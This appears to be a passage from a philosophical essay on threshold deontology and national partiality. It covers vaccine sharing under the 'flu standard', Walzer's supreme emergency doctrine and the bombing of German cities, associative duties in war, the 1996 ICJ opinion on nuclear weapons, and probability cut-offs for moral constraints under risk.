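Rt measures whether an outbreak is growing, while the flu standard measures how many people it is killing, so the two can require a government to share vaccine at very different times. Suppose that each infected person infects 0.9 others and that each round of infection takes five days. If deaths start at 3,000 a day and fall in step with infections, they will take about 28 rounds, or nearly five months, to reach 150 a day. Roughly 140,000 people will die in the meantime. From the first day, the 2020 rule requires the government to release any doses it doesn't need to keep Rt below 1. The flu standard allows it to keep using vaccine to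 save its residents for those five months.

The flu standard can also be the stricter of the two. COVID-19 was far more dangerous to the old than to the young, so a country that vaccinated its elderly first could reduce deaths to the flu level while the virus was still spreading among everyone else. Under the flu standard, it would then have to share vaccines even though Rt was above 1. Emanuel seems to have had this situation in mind, because he introduced the flu standard as a point short of herd immunity, the level of immunity at which outbreaks die out on their own.

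Neither limit determines where the released doses should go. In 2020, Emanuel and colleagues proposed ranking countries by how much harm a dose would prevent, starting with premature deaths. COVAX, the international scheme for buying and distributing COVID-19 vaccines, instead planned to begin by allocating doses in proportion to population. Emanuel pointed out that Ghana and Peru would have received equal amounts because each had about 32 million people, even though Peru had almost 80 times as many cases and deaths. He compared this to an emergency room doctor who gives every patient five minutes regardless of their condition.

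### Is the flu standard arbitrary?

Emanuel and colleagues describe the flu standard as "nonarbitrary and generally accepted". They can explain why their threshold falls where it does, which Ellis argues a deontologist can never do. Governments take steps against influenza every winter, but they don't declare an emergency or close schools. Their behaviour indicates roughly where ordinary risk ends, which is a good reason to set the limit at 150 deaths a day rather than 1,500.

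The number is less definite than it looks, though. The published framework refers to a bad flu season, Fabre to one that is worse than average but not terrible, and Emanuel to a "not-bad" season. His range runs from 36,000 to 60,000 deaths. The daily figure also depends on the period used to average them. Sixty thousand deaths come to 164 a day over a whole year, but 400 a day over five winter months. In June 2021, the United States was still well above the flu level by the first calculation, but by the second it was already below that level and had to share its vaccines.

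Officials could settle this by picking a method and sticking to it. A harder problem is that the flu level reflects a trade-off within one society. Residents put up with flu deaths because most would rather accept the risk than have masks and closures every winter. That is evidence of how they weigh their own safety against their own convenience, but not of how they should weigh it against the lives of foreigners. The standard also rewards caution at home in an odd way, because a country that tolerated only 10,000 flu deaths a year could keep its vaccine for longer than an equally large country that tolerated 60,000.

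The flu standard also leaves out the size of the need abroad. It ends the permission to favor residents when the danger to them becomes small enough, whereas a threshold for permissions is usually set by the harm to outsiders. A government with 200 deaths a day could therefore keep its doses whether they would save a thousand foreigners or a hundred thousand. A threshold deontologist should want a second limit, on how many foreigners may die for each resident saved.

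There is a practical reason for not including one. A health ministry can count its own country's deaths, but it would have to forecast how many lives the same doses would save elsewhere, and it would be tempted to guess low. The flu standard is reasonable as a rule for governments that don't trust one another's forecasts, but less convincing as an account of what they owe foreigners.

### Replies from both sides

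Most of the people who wanted more national priority wrote before the flu standard existed. Lie and Franklin Miller's *Allocating a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) responded to the 2020 proposal by arguing that governments have both a right and a duty to secure vaccine for their own citizens first. They reasoned that international human rights documents make each government responsible for its population's health, that only governments could raise the money to develop a vaccine, and that taxpayers who took that financial risk would expect early access.

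They also cited the 2009 influenza pandemic, when wealthy countries bought enough vaccine for their entire populations. By the time those countries offered their leftover doses to poorer ones, the vaccine was almost useless. Lie and Franklin Miller concluded that a workable scheme has to start from national self-interest. They preferred COVAX, which let countries pool the risk of backing a vaccine that failed and still make their own deals with manufacturers. COVAX aimed for every country to cover 20 per cent of its population before any country went further.

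The events of 2009 are good evidence of how governments will act, but they don't show what governments are morally permitted to do. COVAX was not obviously more realistic, either. It needed at least $5 billion in voluntary donations for poorer countries and had raised about $1.8 billion when they wrote. They also described the 2020 proposal as disregarding national borders, but it let a government keep vaccine until Rt was below 1.

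Ferguson and Caplan (2020), in *Love thy neighbour*, made a more philosophical case. They argued that belonging to a community, and especially holding office in one, creates special obligations to its members. If nationality were irrelevant, a government with enough vaccine for its own health workers would have to hold a lottery among health workers everywhere, or perhaps vaccinate nobody until there was enough for all of them. The second suggestion is unfair to their opponents, since anyone who counts all lives equally would rather use the available doses than withhold them. Ferguson and Caplan did not say how far the special obligation extends, and in a reply to a critic, *Phantom premise and a shape-shifting ism* (2021), they stressed that they had never tried to locate the limit or claimed that duties to citizens are stronger. Their position is therefore compatible with the flu standard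 and with much stricter ones.

A blunter objection is that a country's taxpayers paid for the vaccine, so it belongs to them. Fabre replied that the framework already lets wealthy countries get doses first, so the objection can only be about the doses left over once deaths are down to the flu level. She also doubted that any country had developed the vaccine alone, since vaccine research is international and Britain's health service employs many people from abroad, to the detriment of the countries they left. Most people would also refuse to give a liver to the richer of two dying patients just because he could pay for it. Paying for the vaccine does make it the taxpayers' property, but owners can still have a duty to use their property to save a life, as a man who owns the only rope on a beach has to throw it to someone who is drowning.

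Fabre herself would give compatriots no priority in matters of life and death. If she had to choose whom to rescue from a burning building, she would value the lives of a fellow citizen and a stranger from Madagascar equally. She nevertheless endorses the framework as the second-best principle, because a government that let its own residents die at crisis rates while it shipped vaccine abroad would lose legitimacy in their eyes, and with it much of its ability to deliver public services. People who disagree about whether nationality matters can therefore support the same rule. Shao (2025) makes no concession to national priority, and argues that vaccine nationalism undermined the principle of vaccinating people regardless of nationality and made global distribution more unequal.

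In *Crisis Nationalism* (2021), Beaton, Gadomski and colleagues accept some national partiality, but on conditions that wealthy states would struggle to meet. A state may not favour its own people if doing so denies other countries an equivalent chance to obtain life-preserving goods, worsens existing injustice, or is possible only because of unfair advantages. They cite an estimate that rich countries, with 14 per cent of the world's population, had secured 53 per cent of the most promising vaccines.

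The condition about unfair advantages is the most far-reaching. If a country could outbid Zimbabwe only because of past injustice, it may have had no permission to favour its residents, however many of them were dying. The condition is too strong as a rule for emergencies, since a health minister can't resolve disputes about colonial history before deciding where to send next week's shipment. It is more plausible as a reason for such a country to do more in other ways, such as paying for vaccine factories abroad.

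### Theories of how far partiality extends

The framework puts a threshold on a permission. Samantha Brennan holds that permissions have thresholds, as rights do, but lower ones, even when the permission and the right protect a good of the same size. Suppose a man could save several strangers by giving up his arm. On her view, it would take fewer lives at stake to make this his duty than to permit someone else to cut off his arm against his will.

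He loses an arm either way, so the difference can't come from how much he loses. It seems to come from whether he acts or somebody acts on him. By the same reasoning, a country might have a duty to release its vaccine doses long before its neighbours would be justified in raiding the warehouse. Brennan's view also makes a low limit like the flu standard less surprising.

McMahan holds that how much partiality is permissible depends on whether one is giving benefits, preventing harm or causing harm. The most partiality is permissible in giving benefits. For example, a parent may buy their own child an expensive present even though the money would do more good if spent on toys for poorer children. Less is permissible in preventing harm, though most people think a parent may save their own child rather than two strangers. Very little is permissible in causing harm. A parent may not kill an innocent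 child even if the organs would save two of their own children. McMahan adds that the restrictions on favouring members of one's nation are probably tighter, because national ties are weaker than family ties.

Sending vaccine abroad prevents harm, which puts it in the middle of his range. Some priority for residents is therefore defensible, but less than a parent could claim for a child. If a parent may save their own child rather than two strangers, but perhaps not rather than a hundred, a government's limit should be lower. This supports the second limit, which the flu standard lacks.

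McMahan traces national duties to fair play between people who cooperate and to gratitude towards the nation for its culture and institutions. He doubts that a shared language or character could create them, since many foreigners share those traits and many compatriots lack them. Fair play fits the framework's focus on residents. A foreign nurse who works in a country's hospitals has contributed to its response to the pandemic, and the other residents owe her something in return. But this debt is limited, and it's hard to see how it could entitle her to a booster of little use to her while someone abroad dies without a first dose.

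In a 2007 passage that Beaton and colleagues quote, David Miller imagines a flu pandemic in which a government has enough vaccine for only a limited number of vulnerable people. He thinks the government is permitted to treat all its vulnerable citizens before sending any surplus abroad, even if some foreigners are in greater danger and will get nothing from their own health services. His example covers only the vulnerable, so it doesn't support vaccinating healthy young adults at home before sending doses abroad. A country that had protected its elderly would often have been close to meeting the flu standard anyway.

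Miller accepts another limit besides the bar on violating foreigners' basic rights. When scarcity prevents a state from meeting foreigners' basic needs, he thinks it must also try to change the background conditions so that those needs are more likely to be met in time. Beaton and colleagues take this to include giving economic aid and suspending patents so that other countries can make generic vaccines. A government could therefore be entitled to keep vaccines for its residents and still owe help of this kind to the people who went without them.

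Thomas Pogge, a philosopher best known for his work on global poverty, allows priority for compatriots in positive duties to help people, but not in negative duties not to harm them. He holds that a relationship can add to what we owe our associates without reducing what we owe everyone else. Two people can't release themselves from their duties to a third by promising to look after each other, and he thinks a nation can't either. He also argues that wealthy states harm the poor far more than they admit, because they impose international rules, including rules on patents, that foreseeably keep people in poverty. If he is right, a good deal of what wealthy countries call aid is partial compensation for harm, and compatriots have no prior claim to it.

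### Withholding help and inflicting harm

If Pogge and Miller are right, it matters a lot whether a government that keeps vaccines for its residents is harming foreigners or merely failing to help them. Beaton and colleagues argue that buying more doses than a country needs deprives other people of a basic good. They say the same of the American attempt to buy up the world's supply of remdesivir, an antiviral drug for COVID-19. Their argument is persuasive when the stock already exists and poorer buyers would otherwise have had it. It's less so when a state paid for production that would not have happened without its money, because keeping those doses leaves foreigners no worse off than if the doses had never been made. Emanuel regarded Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up vaccine development, as necessary for getting enough vaccine for the rest of the world as well as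 for Americans.

A state that adds to a global risk can't usually defend itself in this way. Suppose a government runs a research programme that would make its citizens richer but might release a lethal virus. If the virus escapes, it will kill foreigners who would have been safe had the government done nothing. The government will have caused their deaths, and on McMahan's account partiality has the least force in such cases. Whether partiality could ever justify killing foreigners is disputed even for a nation fighting for its survival in war.

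The number in the flu standard therefore can't be applied to such a programme. Under that standard, the United States must be willing to bear roughly 60,000 deaths a year among its own residents before it may refuse to share vaccine. It doesn't follow that it may impose a risk of 60,000 deaths on other countries for its own benefit. The programme should be compared with the risks that one country may impose on another without its agreement, and people's attitudes to their own winter flu don't show which risks those are.

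The virus may never escape, and a deontologist could hold that a small enough chance of killing people is closer to withholding help than to killing. But governments have less opportunity to correct a mistake about a global risk. A health ministry that finds in July that it kept too many doses in June can still ship them and save lives, although some people will have died because of the delay. If the research programme is more dangerous than its managers believed, they may find out only after the virus has spread.

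## Britain's bombing of German cities and the claim of national survival

In November 1940, after a German air raid on Coventry, Britain ordered its bomber crews to aim at the centres of German cities. Five months earlier, a directive had forbidden indiscriminate bombing. By early 1942 the crews had orders to aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, made working-class housing the main target and thought the raids could leave a third of the German population homeless by 1943. Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), attributes some 300,000 German deaths, most of them civilian, and 780,000 serious injuries to the policy.

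Deliberately killing civilians plainly infringes the constraint against killing the innocent. Walzer, an American political theorist, nevertheless argues that Britain was justified in bombing German cities early in the war, because defeat would have been so terrible. His threshold allows a state to kill outsiders, whereas the flu standard limits what a state may do for its own people.

### A danger both close and extreme

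Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" about Britain's situation in 1939, and Walzer turned it into a doctrine. A country is in a supreme emergency when it faces a danger that is imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Politicians often rely on imminence alone. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, wrote in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer answers that it matters what will happen if the man loses. Defeat can mean an indemnity, the loss of a province, or the murder of millions. An army may have its back to the wall in all these cases, but only the threat of mass murder could justify attacking civilians.

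Walzer sums up his position as "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall". Once they are, the only restraints left are that the act must be useful and its harm proportionate to the good it does. Alexander and Moore leave open how someone past the threshold should decide. Walzer's answer is that she should decide by calculating the consequences, which she may not do before then. He also insists that the victims keep their rights. In Thomson's terms, the early raids infringed the rights of German civilians without violating them, and the leaders who ordered the raids had to accept the guilt.

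Walzer contrasts his doctrine with what he calls the sliding scale, which lets an army break more rules the more just its cause is. This is different from Thomson's sliding threshold. Walzer rejects the sliding scale because most armies believe their cause is just, so the scale would let them gradually weaken civilians' rights.

On his account, Britain's supreme emergency lasted from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. France had fallen, Germany was winning everywhere, and bombing was the only way Britain could attack Germany itself. British bombers could fly effectively only at night, and they were very inaccurate. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes sent out managed to attack their target, and only a third of those, or roughly two in nine of all planes sent, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. A crew that aimed at a factory would probably miss it and hit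 people's homes, so Britain had to choose between bombing cities and giving up strategic bombing.

In July 1942 Churchill said that bombing had been Britain's plan for winning when it was fighting alone, but that Russian successes and American troops and weapons had opened up other possibilities. Walzer thinks the city raids had no justification from then on, and the great majority of the German civilians they killed died after the emergency had passed. The raids continued until 1945, when they destroyed Dresden. Walzer puts the death toll there at about 100,000, but a commission of historians appointed by the city concluded in 2010 that no more than 25,000 people had died.

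Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, argued that the later raids would save lives overall by ending the war sooner. Walzer doubts this, and denies that a faster victory, or one with fewer deaths, could justify them anyway. He makes a similar objection to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. American officials said that it spared both countries an invasion of Japan, which their advisers thought might cause a million American casualties and many more Japanese ones. But the invasion was the Americans' own plan, and they needed it only because they had demanded unconditional surrender. The United States in 1945 was therefore trying to avoid something it would otherwise do itself, whereas Britain in 1940 was trying to prevent something Germany would do. A government cannot strengthen its case by adding to the danger, and neither can the police who lure a man in a wheelchair towards a bomb.

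The early raids are harder to defend than Walzer suggests. Hitler had postponed the invasion of Britain in September 1940, two months before the order to aim at city centres. Britain could still have lost the war later, but the threat was then "imminent" only if the word covers a defeat that might have been years away.

It's also unclear how much difference the raids could make. Walzer describes the decision as a wager of a certain crime against an immeasurable evil, and he declines to put numbers on it. Let *p* be the probability of a Nazi victory without the city raids and *q* the probability with them. The raids then reduce the probability of disaster by:

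*p − q.*

Walzer supposes that Britain's chance of winning would have been radically lower without the raids, and he expects leaders to take the best advice available and look for alternatives. In effect he has a probability cut-off, below which a possible disaster does not settle what a government may do. Without one, any reduction in the risk of a literally immeasurable evil would justify 300,000 deaths. But Walzer doesn't say where the cut-off is, and a bomber force that usually missed by more than five miles may not have met it.

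Some of Walzer's critics have focused on intention. Alex Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, would let a state in an emergency expose enemy civilians to greater risk, provided it foresees their deaths but does not intend them. This doctrine is more cautious than Walzer's, but it would have done little to protect people in Hamburg in 1941 because, as Walzer points out, bombers aiming at a factory could be expected to miss it. Michael Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, thinks instead that leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to do something that they foresee will kill innocent people, whether or not they intend the deaths. If Neu is right, a government cannot excuse a policy that endangers foreigners merely by saying that it means them no harm.

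### Whether one nation's survival is enough

Nazi Germany threatened much more than Britain. Churchill said that its victory would be fatal to the independent life of every small country in Europe, and Walzer agrees. Britain in 1940 might therefore have passed the threshold for overriding the rights of innocent people even if only a threat to humanity at large is enough. To test whether a threat to one nation could be enough, Walzer imagines that Britain alone had faced the same danger. He is inclined to think that its leaders could still have overridden those rights, though "not without hesitation and worry".

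Walzer hesitates to let a nation kill innocent people to save itself, because individuals have no such right. A woman whom an attacker is about to kill may fight the attacker, but she may not kill a bystander to save herself. He denies that the number of lives at stake justifies an exception for nations, since large nations would then have rights that small ones lacked. He also doesn't believe that communities have a transcendent value of their own. This leaves him with two arguments for the exception. The first is that leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, but not their countrymen. The second is that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but a world where entire peoples are enslaved or massacred would be unbearable.

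The argument about leaders is weak, because a prime minister's duty to protect citizens doesn't settle what she may do to foreigners. A guardian may not give away a child's inheritance out of generosity, but that doesn't entitle him to steal from other children to increase it.

The argument about peoples is better because it explains why destroying a nation seems worse than killing the same number of people scattered across the world. In a later essay, which Calder quotes in *Walzer and War*, Walzer says that a community whose "ongoingness" is threatened faces the greatest loss imaginable except the destruction of humanity. But even if losing a people is worse than the deaths of its members, the number of victims still matters, and Walzer himself requires proportionality once the threshold is crossed. A nation of 50,000 people that killed 300,000 foreign civilians to survive would struggle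 to meet that requirement, so small nations may have narrower rights after all.

Walzer also needs to explain more clearly what he means by survival. His examples are enslavement and extermination, but he writes too of the survival and freedom of political communities. A conquered country can lose its independence but keep its language, its customs and almost all its people. If losing independence alone counted as a supreme emergency, many ordinary defeats would qualify.

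Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers what has to be at stake and whether a country's enemies could invoke the doctrine too. If the survival of any nation is enough, two nations that each face destruction could both be permitted to massacre the other's civilians. William Lund, who defends Walzer in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (2011), presents the exemption as a narrow one for nations fighting a just war, which would exclude Nazi Germany. But the children of an aggressor nation have as much to lose as anyone else's, so survival can't be the whole justification if only one side may appeal to it. A threat to all of humanity doesn't raise this problem, because both sides would have the same reason to prevent it.

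A nation's survival is a plausible threshold if most of its people would otherwise be killed or enslaved. It's much less plausible if the nation would only lose its independence or its leading position. This distinction also matters when governments say they must build advanced AI before a rival does.

### Giving more weight to compatriots' lives

Partiality could also help justify harm to outsiders by making each citizen's life count for more than an outsider's. Suppose that Free French pilots in the Second World War could bomb a munitions factory in occupied France, killing 100 French civilians, or an equally useful one in Germany, killing 200 Germans. The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks pilots in this position should bomb the German factory to spare their compatriots. Thomas Hurka, another philosopher, argues that a justified military campaign may kill more enemy civilians as a side effect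 than the compatriots it saves.

In *Partiality and Weighing Harm to Non-Combatants*, David Lefkowitz (2009) rejects both claims. Kamm compares the state to a person who may steer a runaway trolley towards a stranger to avoid being hit herself. Lefkowitz points out that this person would lose her life, whereas France would survive the deaths of 100 citizens. She is also deciding whom to save from a trolley already in motion, while a pilot decides whom to harm. Even if the comparison worked, it would show only that pilots may favour their compatriots, not that they should. The difference between saving and harming is his strongest point, and McMahan's limits on partiality support it.

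*Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* offers a way to defend favouring compatriots in war even though it seems wrong to steer a trolley towards a foreigner to save a compatriot. A trade unionist has reason to favour fellow members in wage negotiations, but not to help them refinance their mortgages. Shared nationality might likewise matter in war but not in a trolley case. This removes an objection to partiality in war, but doesn't show how many foreign deaths it could justify.

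Seth Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, gives a more detailed argument. Associative duties are special obligations that come from valuable relationships, such as those between parents and children, friends, or soldiers who serve together. Most philosophers deny that such duties can override a stranger's right not to be killed. Lazar thinks they sometimes can, and he argues for this with three cases about a woman who can deflect meteors with a missile launcher:

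- A meteor will kill five people. If she deflects it, it will kill one bystander instead. Lazar thinks she should deflect it.
- One meteor will kill five people and another will kill her daughter. She has one missile, and the meteor she deflects will land harmlessly. He thinks she should save her daughter.
- A meteor will kill her daughter. If she deflects it, it will kill one bystander.

If saving the five matters more than not killing the bystander, and saving her daughter matters more than saving the five, then saving her daughter matters more than not killing the bystander. Lazar concludes that the mother should deflect the third meteor.

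He illustrates the reasoning with arbitrary numbers. The reasons against killing the bystander total 1,000, with 100 coming from the bystander's interests and 900 from the wrongness of killing. The reasons to save each stranger total 210, and the reasons to save the daughter total 1,100. Killing the bystander would therefore be wrong if it saved four strangers (840) but right if it saved five (1,050) or the daughter alone, so partiality reduces the threshold from five lives to one.

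The argument is less secure if each case shows only what the woman is permitted to do. Lazar adapts an example of Kamm's in which someone may miss an appointment to save a drowning child at great risk to herself. Because of the risk, she may also play golf instead of attempting the rescue, but it doesn't follow that she may miss the appointment to play golf. Lazar therefore prefers the version in which the woman is required to act in every case. That version requires her to kill one person to save five strangers, which many people would say is only permitted.

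To apply his conclusion to war, Lazar describes a village of 100 families attacked by raiders who have tied innocent people to their horses. The villagers may defend their own families even if some of these human shields die. They later appoint their best fighters as guards, and Lazar thinks the guards may do what the families could have done for themselves. In his view, an army likewise carries out its citizens' duties to protect one another. He doesn't have to claim that compatriots as such owe each other anything special, because most people's friends and relatives live in the same country as they do.

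That is an ingenious way to get from families to nations, but it's unclear how to add up the duties. A citizen loved by ten people could count for more than one loved by nobody, although an army surely owes them equal protection. And if the army counted every citizen as somebody's daughter, it would give strangers a weight that no individual soldier could claim for them.

### McMahan's objection and Lazar's reply

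McMahan (2013), in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, objects that Lazar's cases are too unlike war. The woman redirects a meteor that is already falling, whereas soldiers almost always create a new threat by firing a weapon or dropping a bomb. To show that this difference matters, McMahan cites Philippa Foot's case in which doctors can save five patients only by releasing a gas that will kill another patient as a side effect. Many people who would divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one think that releasing the gas would be wrong. McMahan thinks the woman would have to let the meteor fall, even on her daughter, if she could stop it only with an explosion that would itself kill a bystander.

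He also points out that the woman doesn't intend the bystander's death, whereas soldiers usually mean to kill the enemy soldiers they shoot. Such strong duties are plausible only in the closest relationships, since nobody may kill a bystander to save a neighbour. A soldier hardly ever knows that a particular shot will save his child, and at most he knows that it may slightly reduce the danger to someone he loves.

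Soldiers often know that they are saving a comrade, but McMahan doubts that this helps justify killing. Philosophers of war call people liable to be killed if they have lost their right not to be killed through their own actions. A soldier on the unjust side who is about to kill a soldier on the just side is already liable, so friendship isn't needed to justify shooting him. Soldiers on the unjust side formed their bond by doing wrong together, and the comrade they want to protect may be liable himself. McMahan allows that loyalty may sometimes strengthen the case for soldiers on the just side.

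In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar says that some killings of people who are not liable are worse than others, and that the meteor cases show associative duties can justify the less serious ones. McMahan thinks that intending a death makes killing wrong in a fundamentally different way. Lazar considers intention one factor among several, including the victim's vulnerability and the killer's recklessness. He believes that even intentionally killing soldiers is often no worse than deflecting the meteor onto a bystander.

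Lazar's answer on intention is reasonable, but he doesn't address the objection about creating new threats, which matters more for state policy. A government that bombs a city, or starts a programme that might kill people abroad, creates a new danger rather than redirecting an existing one. If McMahan is right about the gas and the explosion, the meteor cases give such a government very little support.

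### Why Lazar excludes bombing civilians

Lazar denies that associative duties could ever have justified deliberately bombing German civilians. He gives four reasons why killing civilians is usually worse than killing soldiers. Armies generally kill soldiers to remove a threat, but they attack civilians to make use of their suffering, for instance to break a nation's will to fight. Civilians are less likely than soldiers to have done anything that makes them liable to be killed. Most soldiers have to some extent chosen to put themselves in danger. Civilians are also less able to defend themselves.

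McMahan finds the last reason implausible, because it implies that killing soldiers with long-range artillery is worse than killing them in close combat. But the first reason is enough to condemn the raids Cherwell recommended, because they used the suffering of people in working-class districts as a means of destroying morale. Lazar likewise says that a doctor who kills someone for their organs to save a relative acts wrongly because the doctor uses the victim.

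Lazar's view is more permissive about side effects. An army that bombs a military target to protect its own people may be able to justify more civilian deaths than it could if it were protecting strangers. But the relationships he relies on give people associative duties to protect one another's lives, and it is less plausible that parents owe it to their children to protect a democratic constitution. His argument therefore doesn't justify a war against an enemy that threatens only a country's territory or political institutions. Lazar thinks other arguments might, but a government that relied on associative duties could not use the loss of independence alone to lower the threshold for killing foreigners.

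### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court's response, *Legality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons* (1996), is an advisory opinion, so it is not binding. The court found that using the weapons would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but said it could not "conclude definitively" whether their use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", in which a state's survival would be at stake.

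The fourteen judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, decided the matter with his casting vote. Among the opponents, Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in all circumstances, while Judge Higgins objected that the court should have answered the question.

The opinion therefore leaves open whether a threat to a state's survival can make it lawful to use nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice said that its task was to state the law, not make it. It also held that states may not suspend the right to life even in a national emergency, although in wartime the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. In a separate declaration, Bedjaoui warned that a state fighting for its survival with nuclear weapons could endanger all of humanity, and that it would be foolhardy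 to put the state's survival first without hesitation. This is close to the question that Walzer found difficult, except that here the danger to humanity is a reason against the state's use of extreme measures.

Neutral countries have an even stronger complaint than enemy civilians, since their governments have attacked nobody. On 8 April 1940, Britain mined neutral Norway's waters to cut off Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore. Germany invaded Norway the next day. Walzer would let a state override a neutral country's rights in a supreme emergency, but he condemns the mining because Britain was then seeking a quick victory rather than trying to avoid defeat.

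The judges affirmed in 1996 that neutrality is a fundamental principle and that, subject to the UN Charter, it applies in every international armed conflict, whatever weapons are used. Some states had argued that neutrality rules out any weapon whose effects cannot be kept within the territory of the countries at war. The judges recorded the argument but did not decide whether radioactive fallout that drifted into a neutral country would breach its neutrality, or whether the attacker's survival could excuse such a breach.

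## Shooting a skier who may be innocent

British crews who aimed at built-up areas could be sure they would kill innocent people. A constraint is harder to apply when nobody knows whether an act would infringe it. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, discuss a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Someone with a rifle can save them only by shooting him dead. He may be trying to kill them, or he may not know they are there.

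The case rests on the assumption that the shooter may kill a culpable attacker to save others but may not kill an innocent person, even one who is about to cause ten deaths by accident. Huemer points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) that many absolutists would reject this assumption. He prefers the example of criminal trials, which raises a problem of the same form. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit, yet courts convict people on evidence that leaves some doubt.

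### Any chance, certainty or a cut-off

The strictest rule would forbid the shot if there were any chance that the skier is innocent. It would also forbid nearly everything else, because nearly any act has some chance of infringing a constraint. Huemer gives the example that whatever a person does today might break a promise she has forgotten. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological Decision Theory*, quotes Shelly Kagan's remark that people who tried to avoid every chance of killing would "have to stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

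A deontologist might try to save the strict rule by applying it only to what people intend. A commuter could then drive to work, since she doesn't intend to run anyone over. But people can be wrong about their own intentions. A more serious objection, from Huemer, is that the shooter certainly intends to kill the skier but doesn't know whether the skier is innocent. The deontologist also can't limit the constraint to killers who specifically want their victims to be innocent. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten its government would then comply with it, since his plan would work just as well if everyone in the city were a soldier.

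The most lenient rule would forbid the shot only when *p* is 1. A shooter is hardly ever completely certain that the skier is innocent, so the constraint would almost never apply. A shooter who was 99.9 per cent sure could kill him if enough lives depended on it. A rule that permits the shot if the skier is in fact guilty doesn't help, because the shooter has no way to find out whether he is.

That leaves a probability cut-off somewhere in between. The shooter may fire if *p* is below some level *t*, but not otherwise. This seems closest to what people actually do, but any value of *t* looks arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks how an act could be entirely permissible at a probability of 0.27 and strictly forbidden at 0.28. Ellis made much the same complaint about the number of lives that could justify a murder. Probability cut-offs also have a problem of their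 own when there is more than one skier.

### Two skiers and a hundred small steps

Suppose that *t* is 5 per cent and that two skiers are heading down separate paths, each about to kill a different group of ten. Each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, and the two chances are independent. The shooter may kill either skier, since 4 is less than 5. But if he shoots both, the probability that he kills at least one innocent person is:

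*1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784.*

That is about 7.8 per cent, which is above the cut-off, so he may take each shot considered alone but not both. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem, because permissions for separate acts don't combine into a permission for all of them.

The cut-off violates Huemer's principle that if it's right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it's right to do both. The "whether or not" conditions exclude cases like that of a bomb disposal officer who can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but would set it off by cutting both. Once she has cut one wire, she must leave the other alone. The principle does apply to the skiers, because they are on separate paths and shooting one changes nothing about the other.

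For *n* independent acts that each carry a probability *p* of infringing the constraint, the combined probability is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

A government that takes 100 policy steps, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of killing innocent people, runs a total risk of 0.995 per cent. If the cut-off is 0.1 per cent, each step's risk is a tenth of that, so officials who review the steps one at a time will never have to refuse one, even though the programme's total risk is almost ten times the cut-off.

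The obvious remedy is to keep a running total of the risk and stop when it reaches the cut-off. Huemer tests this on a court system that convicts a defendant only if the probability of innocence is less than a thousandth of *t*. If *t* is 5 per cent, that limit is one in 20,000, far stricter than any real court's. But if a million convictions each carried a risk that large, about 50 innocent people would go to prison, and the chance of punishing at least one innocent person would be almost 100 per cent. This rule would therefore forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large country.

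It's also unclear whose acts belong in the total. If every jury's verdicts count, the standard of proof has to rise towards certainty as the courts hear more cases. If each jury counts only its own verdicts, a new jury could convict at 95 per cent, while one that had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent would need 99 per cent. A state can keep a record of its own risks more easily than a jury can, but the result is no better. If each step carried a 0.01 per cent risk, the total would pass 5 per cent at the 513th step, and the state would then have to refuse any later step with the same risk, even one that did far more good than the earlier ones.

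### Whether constraints protect people one at a time

According to Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend cut-offs by arguing that constraints rest on the claims of particular people. Each skier can object to the 4 per cent chance that he is innocent and the shooter kills him, but no one person faces the combined 7.8 per cent chance of wrongful death. If each skier's own risk is acceptable, the shooter may kill both. The same reasoning permits criminal courts, which are bound to convict some innocent people but expose any given defendant to only a small risk.

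This answer works well for the case of the two skiers, but it has bad results when an agent can spread a grave risk thinly over many people. Huemer imagines a cut-off of 10 per cent and a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which would save many more people than it killed.

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian.
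- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10 per cent chance that all of them are innocent civilians and a 90 per cent chance that all of them are soldiers.
- He can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

Shooting the brother is obviously the least bad of these options. But it's the only one that exposes anybody to a risk above 10 per cent, so the individualist view forbids it and allows the other two. If the soldier could only shoot the brother or launch the missile, the view would require him to destroy a city.

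Tenenbaum gives an even starker example, in which a man wants to drive to a shop for running shoes and the city authorities warn him that his car will release a virus if he does. At any moment exactly one person in the world is vulnerable to the virus, and it will travel until it reaches and kills someone who is vulnerable. Each person's risk is about one in seven billion, which is lower than the risk that drivers ordinarily impose on their passengers. Yet the man is almost certain to kill somebody if he drives, and it would plainly be wrong for him to go.

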